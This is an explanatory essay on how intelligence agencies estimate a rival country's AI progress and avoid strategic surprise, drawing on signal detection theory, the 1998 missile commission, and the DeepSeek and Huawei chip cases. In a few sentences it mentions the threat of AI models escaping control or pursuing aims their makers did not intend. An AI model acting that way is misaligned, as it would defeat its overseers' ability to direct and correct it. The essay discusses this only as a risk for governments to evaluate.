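# Judging a rival's AI progress: the limits of intelligence and the risk of strategic surprise

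## What agencies try to learn about a rival's AI, and what counts as surprise

Artificial intelligence (AI) in other countries is now one of the main subjects on which intelligence agencies inform political leaders. In its March 2026 threat assessment, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American agencies, named China "the most capable competitor" of the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Watching foreign AI had become official policy the summer before, when the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that agencies collect and share intelligence on foreign "frontier" projects that may affect national security. Frontier projects are efforts to build the most capable AI models at a given time. The plan also called for regular comparisons of how widely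 American and foreign security services have adopted AI. An agency may judge accurately what a country can build but misjudge what its army actually uses, or the reverse.

Agencies ask these questions to gain time. Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued when the plan came out that earlier warning would help American leaders prepare a response. Nearly all the public writing on the subject is American and concerns China. Chinese agencies presumably ask the same questions about the United States, but they publish far less about how they answer them.

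### From a photograph to a briefing

An *estimate* is an agency's written judgement of something it cannot observe directly. *How the IC Works*, an official guide to the US Intelligence Community's 18 organisations, describes six steps in producing one. Policymakers set priorities, agencies collect information, specialists process it (such as by decoding or translating it), analysts interpret it, briefers deliver the result, and the agencies continually evaluate how useful and accurate their work is.

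Each kind of collection shows a different side of an AI project. Satellite photographs show buildings and power lines. Intercepted signals may carry conversations between managers or traffic between machines. A human agent inside a company can report plans that nobody has written down. Open sources, which are available to anyone, include academic papers, budget documents, financial statements and commercial satellite images, according to *AI and the Future of National Intelligence*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of NSCAI, a commission that advised the US government on AI.

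Analysts then use the evidence they have to infer what they can't observe. Suppose photographs show a new data centre with its own electrical substation. Analysts can estimate roughly how much power the site could draw, and so the largest number of AI chips it could run. They have to judge how many chips it actually holds. Whether those chips are training a new model, and how good that model will be, are further judgements that depend on the first. An analyst can stop partway and offer a range, which policymakers tend to find unsatisfying, or continue to a single answer, which looks more certain than it is.

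Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on estimates in the 1950s and 1960s, explained in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that analysts have to hedge because the things they most want to know about a rival are often the things it guards most closely. Agencies therefore attach words of likelihood to their judgements. In 2025, according to Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, the American agencies judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This was easy to judge because Beijing had published its ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 in a 2017 plan. The strength of an unreleased model is much harder to judge, and analysts may be tempted to write only that a rival "could" have a strong one. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*,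 searched unclassified National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most formal joint judgements, and found that their writers seldom used the standard likelihood words and much more often used terms like "could", which make a forecast impossible to score because no outcome would prove it wrong.

Intelligence agencies have traditionally delivered their findings by briefing officials, as in the President's Daily Brief. In December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA had also begun giving leading American technology companies classified intelligence on Chinese AI through a new internal unit, according to The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026). American agencies had generally refused to pass stolen foreign trade secrets to private firms for commercial advantage. The Post could not establish which firms take part or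 how much they receive. One argument for the change, apart from commercial advantage, is that engineers at a frontier developer can often judge better than a government analyst whether a reported Chinese technique would work, though they also have a commercial stake in how alarming their answer sounds.

An error at any stage can spoil the result. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that analytic judgements are no better than the weakest link in the chain behind them. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, drew four common causes of surprise from past cases, and these fit the stages fairly well:

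- The rival may practise *denial and deception*, hiding real activity from collectors and showing them false activity. Russia dressed up its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises (without fooling Washington, which predicted the invasion in public).
- Analysts discount evidence of what they think will not happen. Before the Tet Offensive of 1968 American analysts detected the Communist build-up in Vietnam, but they did not expect a major attack during the holiday.
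- Information gets stuck between organisations, as it did behind legal and cultural barriers before the attacks of September 11, 2001.
- Leaders busy with current events set the warning aside. Many did so with warnings of a pandemic before COVID-19.

With AI, agencies also have too few people who can understand the evidence. In 2021, NSCAI urged them to collect scientific and technical intelligence faster and to make their analysts far more technically skilled. Analysts need that skill to judge whether a cheaper training method described in a paper works, and so whether the paper is a warning.

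### What makes a surprise strategic

In the traditional military sense, *strategic surprise* happens when a rival acts against expectations, overturns long-held assumptions and so forces a state to change how it protects itself. Langan Riekhof and Lin define a broader *strategic technological surprise*: a development in technology that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. Nobody need have intended it. The person surprised does have to be a decision maker with responsibility for policy in the area, so an event can count even if specialists saw it coming. (Langan Riekhof and Lin class the 2025 release of the R1 model by the Chinese company DeepSeek this way, though it did not shock most AI researchers.)

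Under the "major response" part of the definition, whether a development is strategic depends partly on how policymakers choose to react, as Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge. A modest advance becomes a strategic surprise if a government panics over it, though a calmer government might have received the same news without a major response. Counting surprises is therefore a poor way to grade intelligence agencies.

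Governments can be wrong about whether a technology exists at all. Cold fusion would have been an example if the experiments had held up. This kind of surprise is hard to judge because a breakthrough and a mistake look much alike at the moment of discovery. More often, a government knows that something is possible but gets the date wrong. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years earlier than American analysts had estimated. A familiar technology can also be put to an unexpected use. In Ukraine, soldiers used hobby drones designed for aerial photography to direct artillery and drop grenades. Governments also misjudge how fast a technology will spread. After Edison's light bulb, it took almost 70 years for most American households to get electric light, while smartphones and language models spread across the world far faster.

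Timing, use and spread each require a different kind of monitoring. An agency worried about timing tracks chips and training runs. One worried about use needs sources inside the rival's armed forces, because the same model can draft letters or plan a cyberattack. Evidence of spread appears in more routine sources, such as procurement notices and sales figures.

Langan Riekhof and Lin think a technology's mere existence is less likely to surprise anyone today, because so much research is open. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that AI could make such surprises more likely. Scientific progress has always needed many people and heavy investment, which gave outsiders some view of it. If AI systems make important discoveries inside a data centre, a rival might see almost nothing until someone puts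 the result to use. AI systems already produce original results in mathematics and algorithms, which need no laboratory. It is less clear how much weapons-related science could proceed this way, since most of it still requires physical experiments at some point.

### The parts of an AI project

A frontier AI project uses compute, algorithms, data and staff to produce a trained model. *Compute*, the computing power used to train and run models, is the easiest of these to see. It comes from specialised chips in data centres, which need land, electricity and a great deal of money. Pruet and colleagues put the compute behind the largest models at more than ten billion times that of the largest models of 2010, and they estimated early in 2026 that the United States had over five million chips dedicated to AI. Building on that scale requires chip orders, construction crews and power lines, though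 a state may try to disguise their purpose.

Staff also leave traces, in job advertisements, conference talks and the names on papers. Training data, the text, code and images from which a model learns, leave few traces. Outsiders can see algorithms, the methods for building and training a model, when developers publish them. Otherwise, the algorithms are recorded in a company's code and known to some of its employees.

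The trained model consists of *model weights*, the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run it. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and a model released this way is called an *open-weight model*. Others sell access online. A foreign agency can test either kind much as a customer would. It cannot do this with an *internal model*, which a developer has built and uses but has not released.

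Outsiders see the inputs best, while policymakers mostly want to know about the output. The output also depends on *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Developers can keep the methods that determine it secret, and two identical data centres can produce models of quite different quality. Even access to the model may not reveal everything it can do. Pruet and colleagues point out that current models can solve some problems with a lot of computing time that they fail with a little, so a tester on a small budget may underrate what the owner can do.

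Pruet and colleagues suggest that the early Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to the present. For an intelligence agency, though, a nuclear programme and an AI project are rather different targets:

| | Nuclear weapons programme | Frontier AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | State laboratories and the armed forces | Private firms, with the state as customer, funder or regulator |
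| Research | Secret by default | Much of it published, with some of the best methods held back |
| Key product | Fissile material and the weapons that contain it | A file, which anyone who obtains it can copy |
| Proof of success | A test explosion, which distant instruments can detect | No equivalent; public release is optional |

Private companies' lead in AI helps intelligence agencies in one way, because companies that raise large sums have to tell their investors something, though they have reason to exaggerate it. Pruet and colleagues put American private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024. By comparison, the Defense Department was to spend roughly $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025.

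Model weights are a file that can be copied, which makes a rival's progress harder to track. Someone who steals a bomb's blueprints still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes years to make, while someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them. A rival's position can therefore change in a day, with no new building for a satellite to photograph. Nuclear tests also gave other governments a date and a rough measure of success, although a state can build a simple nuclear weapon without testing it, as the United States did with the design it dropped on Hiroshima. In AI, governments get this information only when a developer decides to release something.

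Chinese analysts would make much the same comparison, but with different material. They have plenty to read, including American companies' financial statements and executives' testimony to Congress, but they cannot download the strongest American models. American analysts can run many of the best Chinese models on their own machines because Chinese developers release them as open weights.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

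An agency can fail to detect a rival's real advance, which is a *missed warning*, or report an advance that has not happened, which is a *false alarm*. McClelland analyzes both errors using signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on spotting aircraft by radar. Evidence comes in degrees, but an agency either warns or stays quiet, so it needs a threshold for warning. A lower threshold means fewer missed warnings but more false alarms.

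The theory separates the choice of threshold from the ability to tell a real advance from noise. The usual measure of that ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real advances that lead to a warning, F is the share of non-events that also lead to one, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations. Take an imaginary agency with a d′ of 2. If it tolerates false alarms in 5 percent of the cases where nothing is happening, it will miss about 36 percent of real advances. Suppose its masters find that unacceptable, and it lowers the threshold until it misses only 12 percent. False alarms then rise to about 20 percent, although its analysts have become neither better nor worse at their work. To reduce both errors at once the agency has to raise d′, through better evidence or better reasoning from the evidence it has.

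McClelland suspects that agencies move their thresholds for raising an alarm after a public failure. The American agencies missed the September 11 attacks and soon afterwards raised a false alarm over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. In the Persian Gulf in May 1987, the crew of the USS *Stark* tracked an Iraqi jet but did not judge it hostile, and its two missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, also in the Gulf, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Two pairs of disasters cannot establish a pattern, and each has other explanations. But laboratory experiments find that people shift their thresholds when the consequences of missed threats and false alarms change.

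When the thing sought is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones. McClelland gives the example of a drug test that catches 95 percent of users and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. In a company with 20 users among 1,000 employees, the test flags 68 people, of whom only 19 (28 percent) use drugs. The same arithmetic would apply to screening data centres for sites belonging to a *covert project*, a large AI effort whose existence or scale a state conceals, and most of the alerts would point at ordinary commercial buildings.

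No agency can have dependable numbers like these for AI. Weather forecasters can work out their hit rate because they find out the next day whether it rained, but an agency may not learn for decades whether a rival was hiding a stronger model in a particular year, and there are very few rivals to learn from. The threshold therefore depends largely on a judgment about which mistake would be worse, being surprised by a real advance or racing against one that never happened.

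## The case for planning on being surprised

Some analysts argue that governments should choose their precautions on the assumption that they won't learn in time that a rival has pulled ahead. These analysts still see some value in intelligence, but they think timely warning is unlikely and a missed warning would be very dangerous.

### Why warning might not come

AI keeps surprising the people who study it professionally. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that in 2021 forecasters predicted the best model would score 12.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. Many thought anything above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the best model scored about 50 percent. In a follow-up contest for 2023, the forecasters again guessed too low, and AI experts guessed lower still.

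Forecasts of larger milestones also shift. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND drafted largely by language models, reviewed predictions of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Between two surveys a year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its experts' forecasts were much more modest than AI laboratory heads' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

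However, these errors concern AI as a whole. If everyone's models improve faster than expected, a government can badly misjudge what a rival will have in two years and still be roughly right about who is ahead. The argument also needs some reason to think that a rival's progress is harder to foresee than one's own.

One reason to plan on being surprised is that a hostile state may not build what companies build. Commercial developers seek similar customers, so their models have a good deal in common. A defence ministry could train a model for one narrow purpose on data that no company holds, and the usual benchmarks would reveal little about it. The state would also have good reason to hide the result. For instance, a model that finds unknown flaws in a rival's software loses much of its value once the rival learns of it and starts fixing them. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI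 research done by AI systems to be the most relevant leading indicator of a sudden jump in capability. They think outsiders inferring that share from indirect signs would estimate it far less accurately than laboratories measuring it internally, even if nobody tried to deceive the outsiders.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued in an opinion article for Fox News that American spy agencies have historically collected intelligence on foreigners, and so never developed a strong ability to compare American technology with everyone else's. A *capability gap*, the time by which one country's models trail another's, depends on both countries' models, but the agencies are equipped to study only one side. This mattered less when government programmes produced the breakthroughs, as with satellite navigation, but companies and universities now produce most of them,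 and officials struggle to keep up. Zegart told a Hoover Institution (2025) podcast that DeepSeek had surprised the CIA but not Stanford's computer scientists. This fits her argument, but it also suggests that someone could have warned the agency.

The public record lends her some support. In its March 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) projected that the number of missiles threatening American territory would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The assessment's short passage on AI gives no figure for how far China trails the United States, though a classified version may. Chinese agencies may suffer less from this blind spot, because the Chinese state has easier access to its own companies. The rest of the argument applies equally to Beijing, since American developers keep their strongest models internal and don't have to tell Chinese planners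 what those models can do.

### A programme for governments that expect no warning

Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, turned this worry into a plan. Philip Zelikow had directed the staff of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. His co-authors were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND. The paper takes no position on how soon AGI will come or how dangerous it will be. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Zelikow said that some scientists fear AI will escape control, others do not, and his group does not know who is right. He concluded that governments need to be able to find out.

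The essay proposes making the US government formally responsible for evaluating two kinds of threat. The first is what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced models, including models quite different from any that private companies in the free world are developing. The second is loss of control over a highly capable model that does not pursue the aims its makers intended. The essay concentrates on the first kind, which would include a rival's secret project.

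Frontier AI companies already test their own models for dangerous capabilities, and by late 2024 government institutes in Britain and the United States had begun to test some of these models before release. These tests measure how much harm a known product could do, for example after a user strips away its safeguards. They do not cover a model that an enemy designs from the start to do harm and trains on military records, police files or readings from its own sensors. Companies are badly placed to investigate such designs. The work is unrelated to their business plans and would probably earn no profit, and they lack the classified intelligence that might show what an enemy is attempting.

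Zelikow and colleagues therefore want governments, with the companies' help, to build some dangerous AI models themselves. Evaluators would take the most advanced models available and push them towards whatever an enemy might train them to do. Some models would be "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". Building them would show how serious a danger is and which countermeasures work against it. It might also be the best way to learn what such a project looks like from outside. If one kind of attack model needed an unusual dataset, for example, agencies could watch for a rival assembling one. The plan is thus meant to improve warning as well as to prepare governments in case warning fails.

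The essay compares this work to vaccine research, in which scientists handle and sometimes develop dangerous pathogens inside heavily protected laboratories. It calls the work "morally challenging" and says that government should regulate its safety and that it will probably need the strictest of the security levels RAND researchers have outlined for AI. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a vaccine researcher usually starts with a natural pathogen, while an evaluator imitating an unseen enemy might create a weapon that the enemy had never thought of. Thieves could then copy the model's weights. A secret American effort to train models for harm would also look to Beijing very much like the hostile project the essay warns about, and Chinese analysts could not easily confirm that its purpose was defensive.

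The essay calls the capacity to do all this a "base camp". It treats building the base camp and pushing for the "summit", AGI itself, as separate decisions, though people often conflate them. Governments should start at once to acquire enough expertise, secure computing and access to frontier models to evaluate the worst dangers and prompt countermeasures. They can decide later whether to pursue AGI as well. Even the base camp would depend on private firms, because Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching those firms' capital or skills. American law already allows the president to compel companies to take part and to claim scarce chips for defence, but Zelikow and colleagues would rather have arrangements that let cooperating companies prosper.

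They also want to involve allies from the beginning, because the talent and the chip supply chain are spread across many countries. A small inner circle would do the dangerous work. It would grow out of the partnership between the British and American AI safety institutes (since renamed the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and would not automatically include all of the Five Eyes, the English-speaking intelligence alliance. They also suggest a larger group of countries that produce AI or supply its hardware. China could join that group if it set up its own safety institute, and it could take part in international scientific assessments of AI, but Zelikow would not admit it to the inner circle.

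### The missile commission of 1998

Washington has received similar advice before. In the 1990s the Clinton administration and the CIA held that the United States would have 15 years' notice before a country such as Iran, Iraq or North Korea could threaten its territory with a long-range missile, according to Brookings' *Everyone's Wrong About 'Star Wars'*. Congress set up a nine-member panel under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary. In July 1998 this panel, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, unanimously rejected the official view in its *Executive Summary*. It concluded that North Korea and Iran could do major damage to the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. For several of those years the United States might not know about the decision. In some plausible scenarios the country "might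 well have little or no warning" before a missile was ready for use.

The Commission's reasoning closely resembles the argument about AI. New missile programmes no longer followed the American and Soviet pattern, because a state that wanted to frighten Washington did not need accurate or reliable missiles and could skip much of the work. Foreign help sped up these programmes, and governments had become better at hiding them. The Commission also judged that North Korea had deployed its medium-range No Dong missile long before the US government realised it.

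For a few weeks the report looked prophetic. Iran tested a medium-range missile that same July, and on 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket. A speaker introducing three of the commissioners, in Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, said that events had validated their work when the ink was hardly dry. Thielmann (2003), in *Rumsfeld Reprise*, came to the opposite verdict after five years. Greg Thielmann, a retired State Department intelligence official, found that none of the emerging missile states had flown anything with even half the range of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). More than two decades later the record is mixed:

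| The Commission's judgement in 1998 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Iran might test its medium-range Shahab 3 at any time | It did so within days |
| North Korea could have an ICBM about five years after deciding to build one | It first flew one in 2017, and the U.S. Intelligence Community now credits it with successful tests of ICBMs that can reach the whole United States |
| Iran could demonstrate an ICBM within five years of a decision | It has not; the 2026 threat assessment judged that before that year's war it could have built one by 2035 if it chose to |
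| Iraq could pose an ICBM threat within ten years | It never did |
| The United States would probably not know of a decision to test the Taepo Dong 2, North Korea's longer-range missile, much before the launch | Satellites showed preparations for weeks before the first test in 2006, which failed |

The Commission was right that North Korea would build ICBMs, and its critics were wrong if they thought the danger imaginary. In January 2026, American defence intelligence counted ten or fewer North Korean ICBMs and no deployed Iranian ones, according to The Washington Times (2026). A month later President Trump told Congress that Iran was working on missiles that would "soon" reach the United States, but Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026) of Reuters reported that American intelligence did not support the claim. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions*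 defends the Commission but concedes that the threats took more than 15 years to mature, which is about as much warning as officials had originally predicted.

Defenders can say that the five years were meant to run from a decision, and that Pyongyang and Tehran may have decided late. Thielmann replies that the wording implied the five years had already begun, so the Commission misjudged either what these states intended or how fast they could work. Spurgeon Keeny, who led the Arms Control Association, pointed out at the time that if a state might have decided years ago without anyone noticing, a missile might appear on any day. No amount of waiting can refute such a forecast, and an estimate of only what a rival "could" do has the same defect.

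The report changed how the agencies wrote their estimates. According to Thielmann, they had previously counted a missile as a threat once a military could operate it. In their 1999 estimate they counted it from its first flight test and emphasised what "could" happen over what was likely, so they dated the threat years earlier on the same evidence. In signal detection terms, they had lowered their threshold. Thielmann also holds the report partly responsible for tens of billions of dollars of missile defence spending and for American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, though North Korea's launch and a Congress already keen on missile defence also contributed. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) complained instead that Congress had held no comparable hearings on terrorism, and that the surprise attack that later struck American cities did not involve a missile.

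### What follows if warning may fail

That a hidden lead might escape notice says nothing about how likely one is. Suppose a government puts the chance of a hidden lead at *p* before hearing from its agencies, and suppose the agencies would detect a real one with probability *H*. If they report nothing, and if false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the chance becomes

p(1 − H) / (1 − pH)

If the initial chance that a rival has a hidden lead is 5 percent, a lack of warnings from agencies that catch 80 percent of real advances lowers it to about 1 percent. If the agencies catch only 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 4 percent, and if they catch nothing, it stays at 5. A lack of warnings from weak agencies is therefore little reassurance, but it never makes a hidden lead more likely than it seemed at the start. Anyone who thinks the chance is high needs separate evidence, such as unexplained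 chip purchases or leading researchers disappearing from public life.

Choosing a precaution requires estimates of its cost, its effect, and the size and likelihood of the loss, and the mere possibility that warning will fail doesn't provide them. A measure that costs $10 billion and would halve a loss of $1 trillion is worth buying if the chance of that loss exceeds 2 percent. If the loss would be $100 billion, the chance has to exceed 20 percent. These figures are invented, and real losses from a rival's AI would be much harder to price, but any real choice depends on the same estimates.

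*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) explains why planners might still want to set probabilities aside for a while. People tend to round small chances down to zero. American agencies did not act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons because they thought the plot highly unlikely. Asking what is possible, and how bad it would be, corrects for this habit but introduces other errors. Frightening scenarios lead people to confuse what could happen with what probably will, and vivid detail makes a story more convincing even though every added detail makes it less likely. In 1960, 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States. Preparing for that unlikely case encouraged hair-trigger alerts, which made an accidental war more likely. Montgomery and Nelson see the same failing in the "one percent doctrine" that fed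 American fears about Iraq, under which officials treated a threat with a 1 percent chance of being real as a certainty.

Those who would plan on surprise can fairly reply that nobody, including the sceptics, knows *p*, and that governments must decide anyway. *Driving in the Dark* (Danzig, 2011) sets out the general case. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, observed that the Pentagon had designed its armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union and then had to use them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where roadside bombs were the danger. He wanted the armed forces to keep trying to improve their forecasts but to buy equipment on the assumption that the forecasts would fail. He proposed five remedies, none of which requires a probability for any particular surprise: decide faster, while postponing the choices that can wait; make factories quicker to switch products; prefer adaptable equipment;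 build more equipment for short use; and keep rival designs alive even if that is less efficient.

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they could prepare for sudden advances in AI the same way. They would also agree on signs that would prompt a rethink, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Matan Chorev and Joel Predd, also of RAND, have urged Washington to plan for an AI crisis before it knows how likely one is.

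This reply works for measures that would be useful in most futures. Better-defended software and officials who can test a frontier model are worth having whether or not China has a secret project, and much of the base camp is similar because it would also help against criminals and loss of control. The reply is weaker for measures that help only if a particular hidden rival exists, or that do harm if it doesn't, and a national race to AGI could be both. The Rumsfeld Commission's actual recommendation, to review every policy that relied on long warning, was easy to carry out and committed nobody to anything. The United States gave up something harder to replace when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia then abandoned START II, which would have halved both countries' strategic weapons.

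## The case that warning was available and went unused

Many scholars of intelligence failure think that warning usually comes but that the people who receive it overlook or disbelieve it. If they are right, planning on being surprised makes less sense. A government that fears a surprise in AI should then worry less about stealing more secrets and more about whether anyone reads, understands and acts on what it already has.

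### Signals, noise and disbelief

The modern form of this argument comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages in 1941, and Wohlstetter thought the country had never had such a complete picture of an enemy. The attack still came as a shock because the real clues, or signals, reached Washington among a mass of irrelevant reports, or noise. The CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor* lists several of her reasons. Reports about Europe competed for the same officials' attention. Three alerts earlier that year had ended without an attack. Only a few people saw the decoded messages, and only briefly, and each assumed the others would interpret them the same way.

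Wohlstetter acknowledged that no person or agency held all the signals at once, that none of the last estimates listed Pearl Harbor among Japan's targets, and that Japan settled on the attack only at the last minute. She advised governments to accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it, which is close to what Danzig recommends. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA official who wrote the review, was more hopeful and thought that America's postwar agencies had already removed many of the weaknesses she described.

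Richard Betts, a political scientist who had worked briefly on the National Security Council staff, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that major intelligence failures owe more to leaders' psychology than to analysts who miss the relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. His *Surprise Attack* (1982) gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but believed he could prevent it by taking no defensive measure that might provoke Hitler.

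Disbelief in warnings can be reasonable. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office man who served from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues brought him predictions of war every year, and he always denied them and was wrong only twice. False alarms also make later warnings less credible. Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when it came. Because the May alarm had proved false, the chief of staff, David Elazar, could no longer win arguments with his intelligence officers when he was right.

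Betts doubted that reorganisation would fix any of this. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American leaders relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on finished analysis. In October 1973 officials made the opposite mistake, setting aside fresh warning signs because analysts had concluded in finished reports that war was unlikely. A rule against either error would encourage the other. Betts was just as wary of worst-case analysis and devil's advocates, which he thought either took too much of leaders' time or created new problems while solving old ones. So a better-organised government might still have failed to use any warning it had.

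### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek began in 2023 as an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model. On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, it released R1, a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in many steps before answering. Anyone could download either model. Within days DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether developers would still need so many of them. Senior officials from both the departing and the arriving administration said the news had surprised them, according to *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

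Very little of this had been secret. The public signs also became much clearer as the release of R1 approached:

| Date | What anyone could find | What it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Profiles in the Chinese press of a start-up pursuing AGI, with a large new office in Beijing's technology district | Serious ambition, of a kind that many Chinese start-ups shared |
| November 2024 | An English translation of an interview with the founder, and an online preview of the reasoning model | The company was close behind OpenAI's newest technique |
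| December 2024 | V3's weights and a detailed technical report | A strong model, trained on modest hardware |
| 20 January 2025 | R1's weights and a paper on its training | A Chinese company could now match the technique at full strength |

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, had written about DeepSeek several times, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. What the intelligence agencies knew remains classified. They may have missed the company, or may have warned officials who were busy with a change of government. The officials' surprise shows only that no warning had made much impression on them.

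Before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI told some of these officials, including people from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. Katrina Mulligan, who works on the company's ties with the military and intelligence agencies, said at a conference in June 2025 that her team had given them this forecast, The Washington Times (2025) reported. DeepSeek caught up five months later, within the forecast range. But OpenAI had expected another American laboratory to get there first, and Mulligan called the discovery that a Chinese one had done so "jarring".

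The officials surprised by Chinese progress had talked with the leading company in the field, which had also overlooked it. This complicates a popular explanation, argued by Langan Riekhof and Lin, that policymakers were surprised because they seldom talked with researchers in universities and industry, who had a more accurate picture. More meetings with industry would have helped only if they had included people who followed Chinese work closely, and American developers had no strong reason to follow it while they saw one another as the main competition.

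Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a House subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) that DeepSeek's most impressive advances were about eight months behind the best American work. He based this on V3, which scored about as well on standard tests as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American developer Anthropic that had reportedly finished training eight months before V3. Mulligan's five-month figure covers only the reasoning technique. On either measure the United States was still ahead, and officials were reacting to a lead that was smaller than they had assumed.

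Fist also thought that V3's low cost was roughly what one should have expected. Across the industry, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls about fourfold a year. Over eight months that comes to a factor of

4^(8/12) ≈ 2.5

Yet by Fist's own estimate, V3 needed some 2,000 chips for three months, while training Sonnet in that time would have taken 20,000 chips of the same kind, or about ten times the computing. At the usual pace, a tenfold saving takes about 20 months. The estimate for Sonnet is an outsider's and could be well off, but if it is roughly right, DeepSeek's engineers did considerably better than the trend, and someone tracking only the trend would have been surprised too.

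Langan Riekhof and Lin explain how DeepSeek did it and why so few people in Washington expected it. American export controls had cut Chinese developers off from the best chips, so DeepSeek tailored its software to the peculiarities of the chips it could get. Programmers had known this approach for decades but had largely dropped it while faster chips kept arriving cheaply. Observers in Washington knew about the chip shortage and concluded that China would fall further behind, without considering that the shortage might push Chinese engineers towards a different method. DeepSeek's founder had described the problem in the November interview, saying that money had never been the difficulty and that the embargo on high-end chips was the problem.

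### Huawei's 7-nanometre chip

Fist compares DeepSeek with an earlier surprise. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei began selling a smartphone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. (The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same space.) American export controls were supposed to keep Chinese factories from making chips that advanced. Fist told Congress that the phone had exposed a blind spot in Washington's understanding of Chinese manufacturing.

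Here too someone had published a warning. In July 2022 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, reported that SMIC was already producing a 7-nanometre chip for a bitcoin-mining machine. But bitcoin chips are much simpler than phone chips, and nobody outside China knew how many SMIC could make or how many it had to throw away. Even after the phone went on sale, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. The early report showed that SMIC had the technique, but for export policy the quantity mattered more, and analysts could learn little about that from examining one chip.

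### How much these cases prove

Wohlstetter warned that it is much easier to sort relevant signals from irrelevant ones after the event. The Cipher Brief's reconstruction relies on this hindsight when it suggests that analysts could have started from Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home city, which runs China's largest voucher scheme for AI computing, worth up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year. But Hangzhou is also home to Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies, and an analyst who followed the subsidies would probably have looked no further. By the end of 2024, Chinese regulators had registered about 300 generative AI services. If ambition, office space and local subsidies had picked out one service in ten, the analyst would have had a list of thirty, which would be of little use as a warning to a president.

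Broader claims are more likely to be right but even less useful. An article from National Defense University Press (NDU Press, 2026) argues that some unexpected AI advance by a rival should not have been a surprise. That claim includes no company or date, and it would have been true of almost any advance in any year.

Predictions made before an event are better evidence than clues assembled afterwards, and SemiAnalysis did write about DeepSeek before the shock. A fair assessment would also count the companies that it and others praised but that failed. Like an agency that is always warning of a threat, a newsletter that praised every Chinese start-up would be right about the one that succeeded without showing any foresight.

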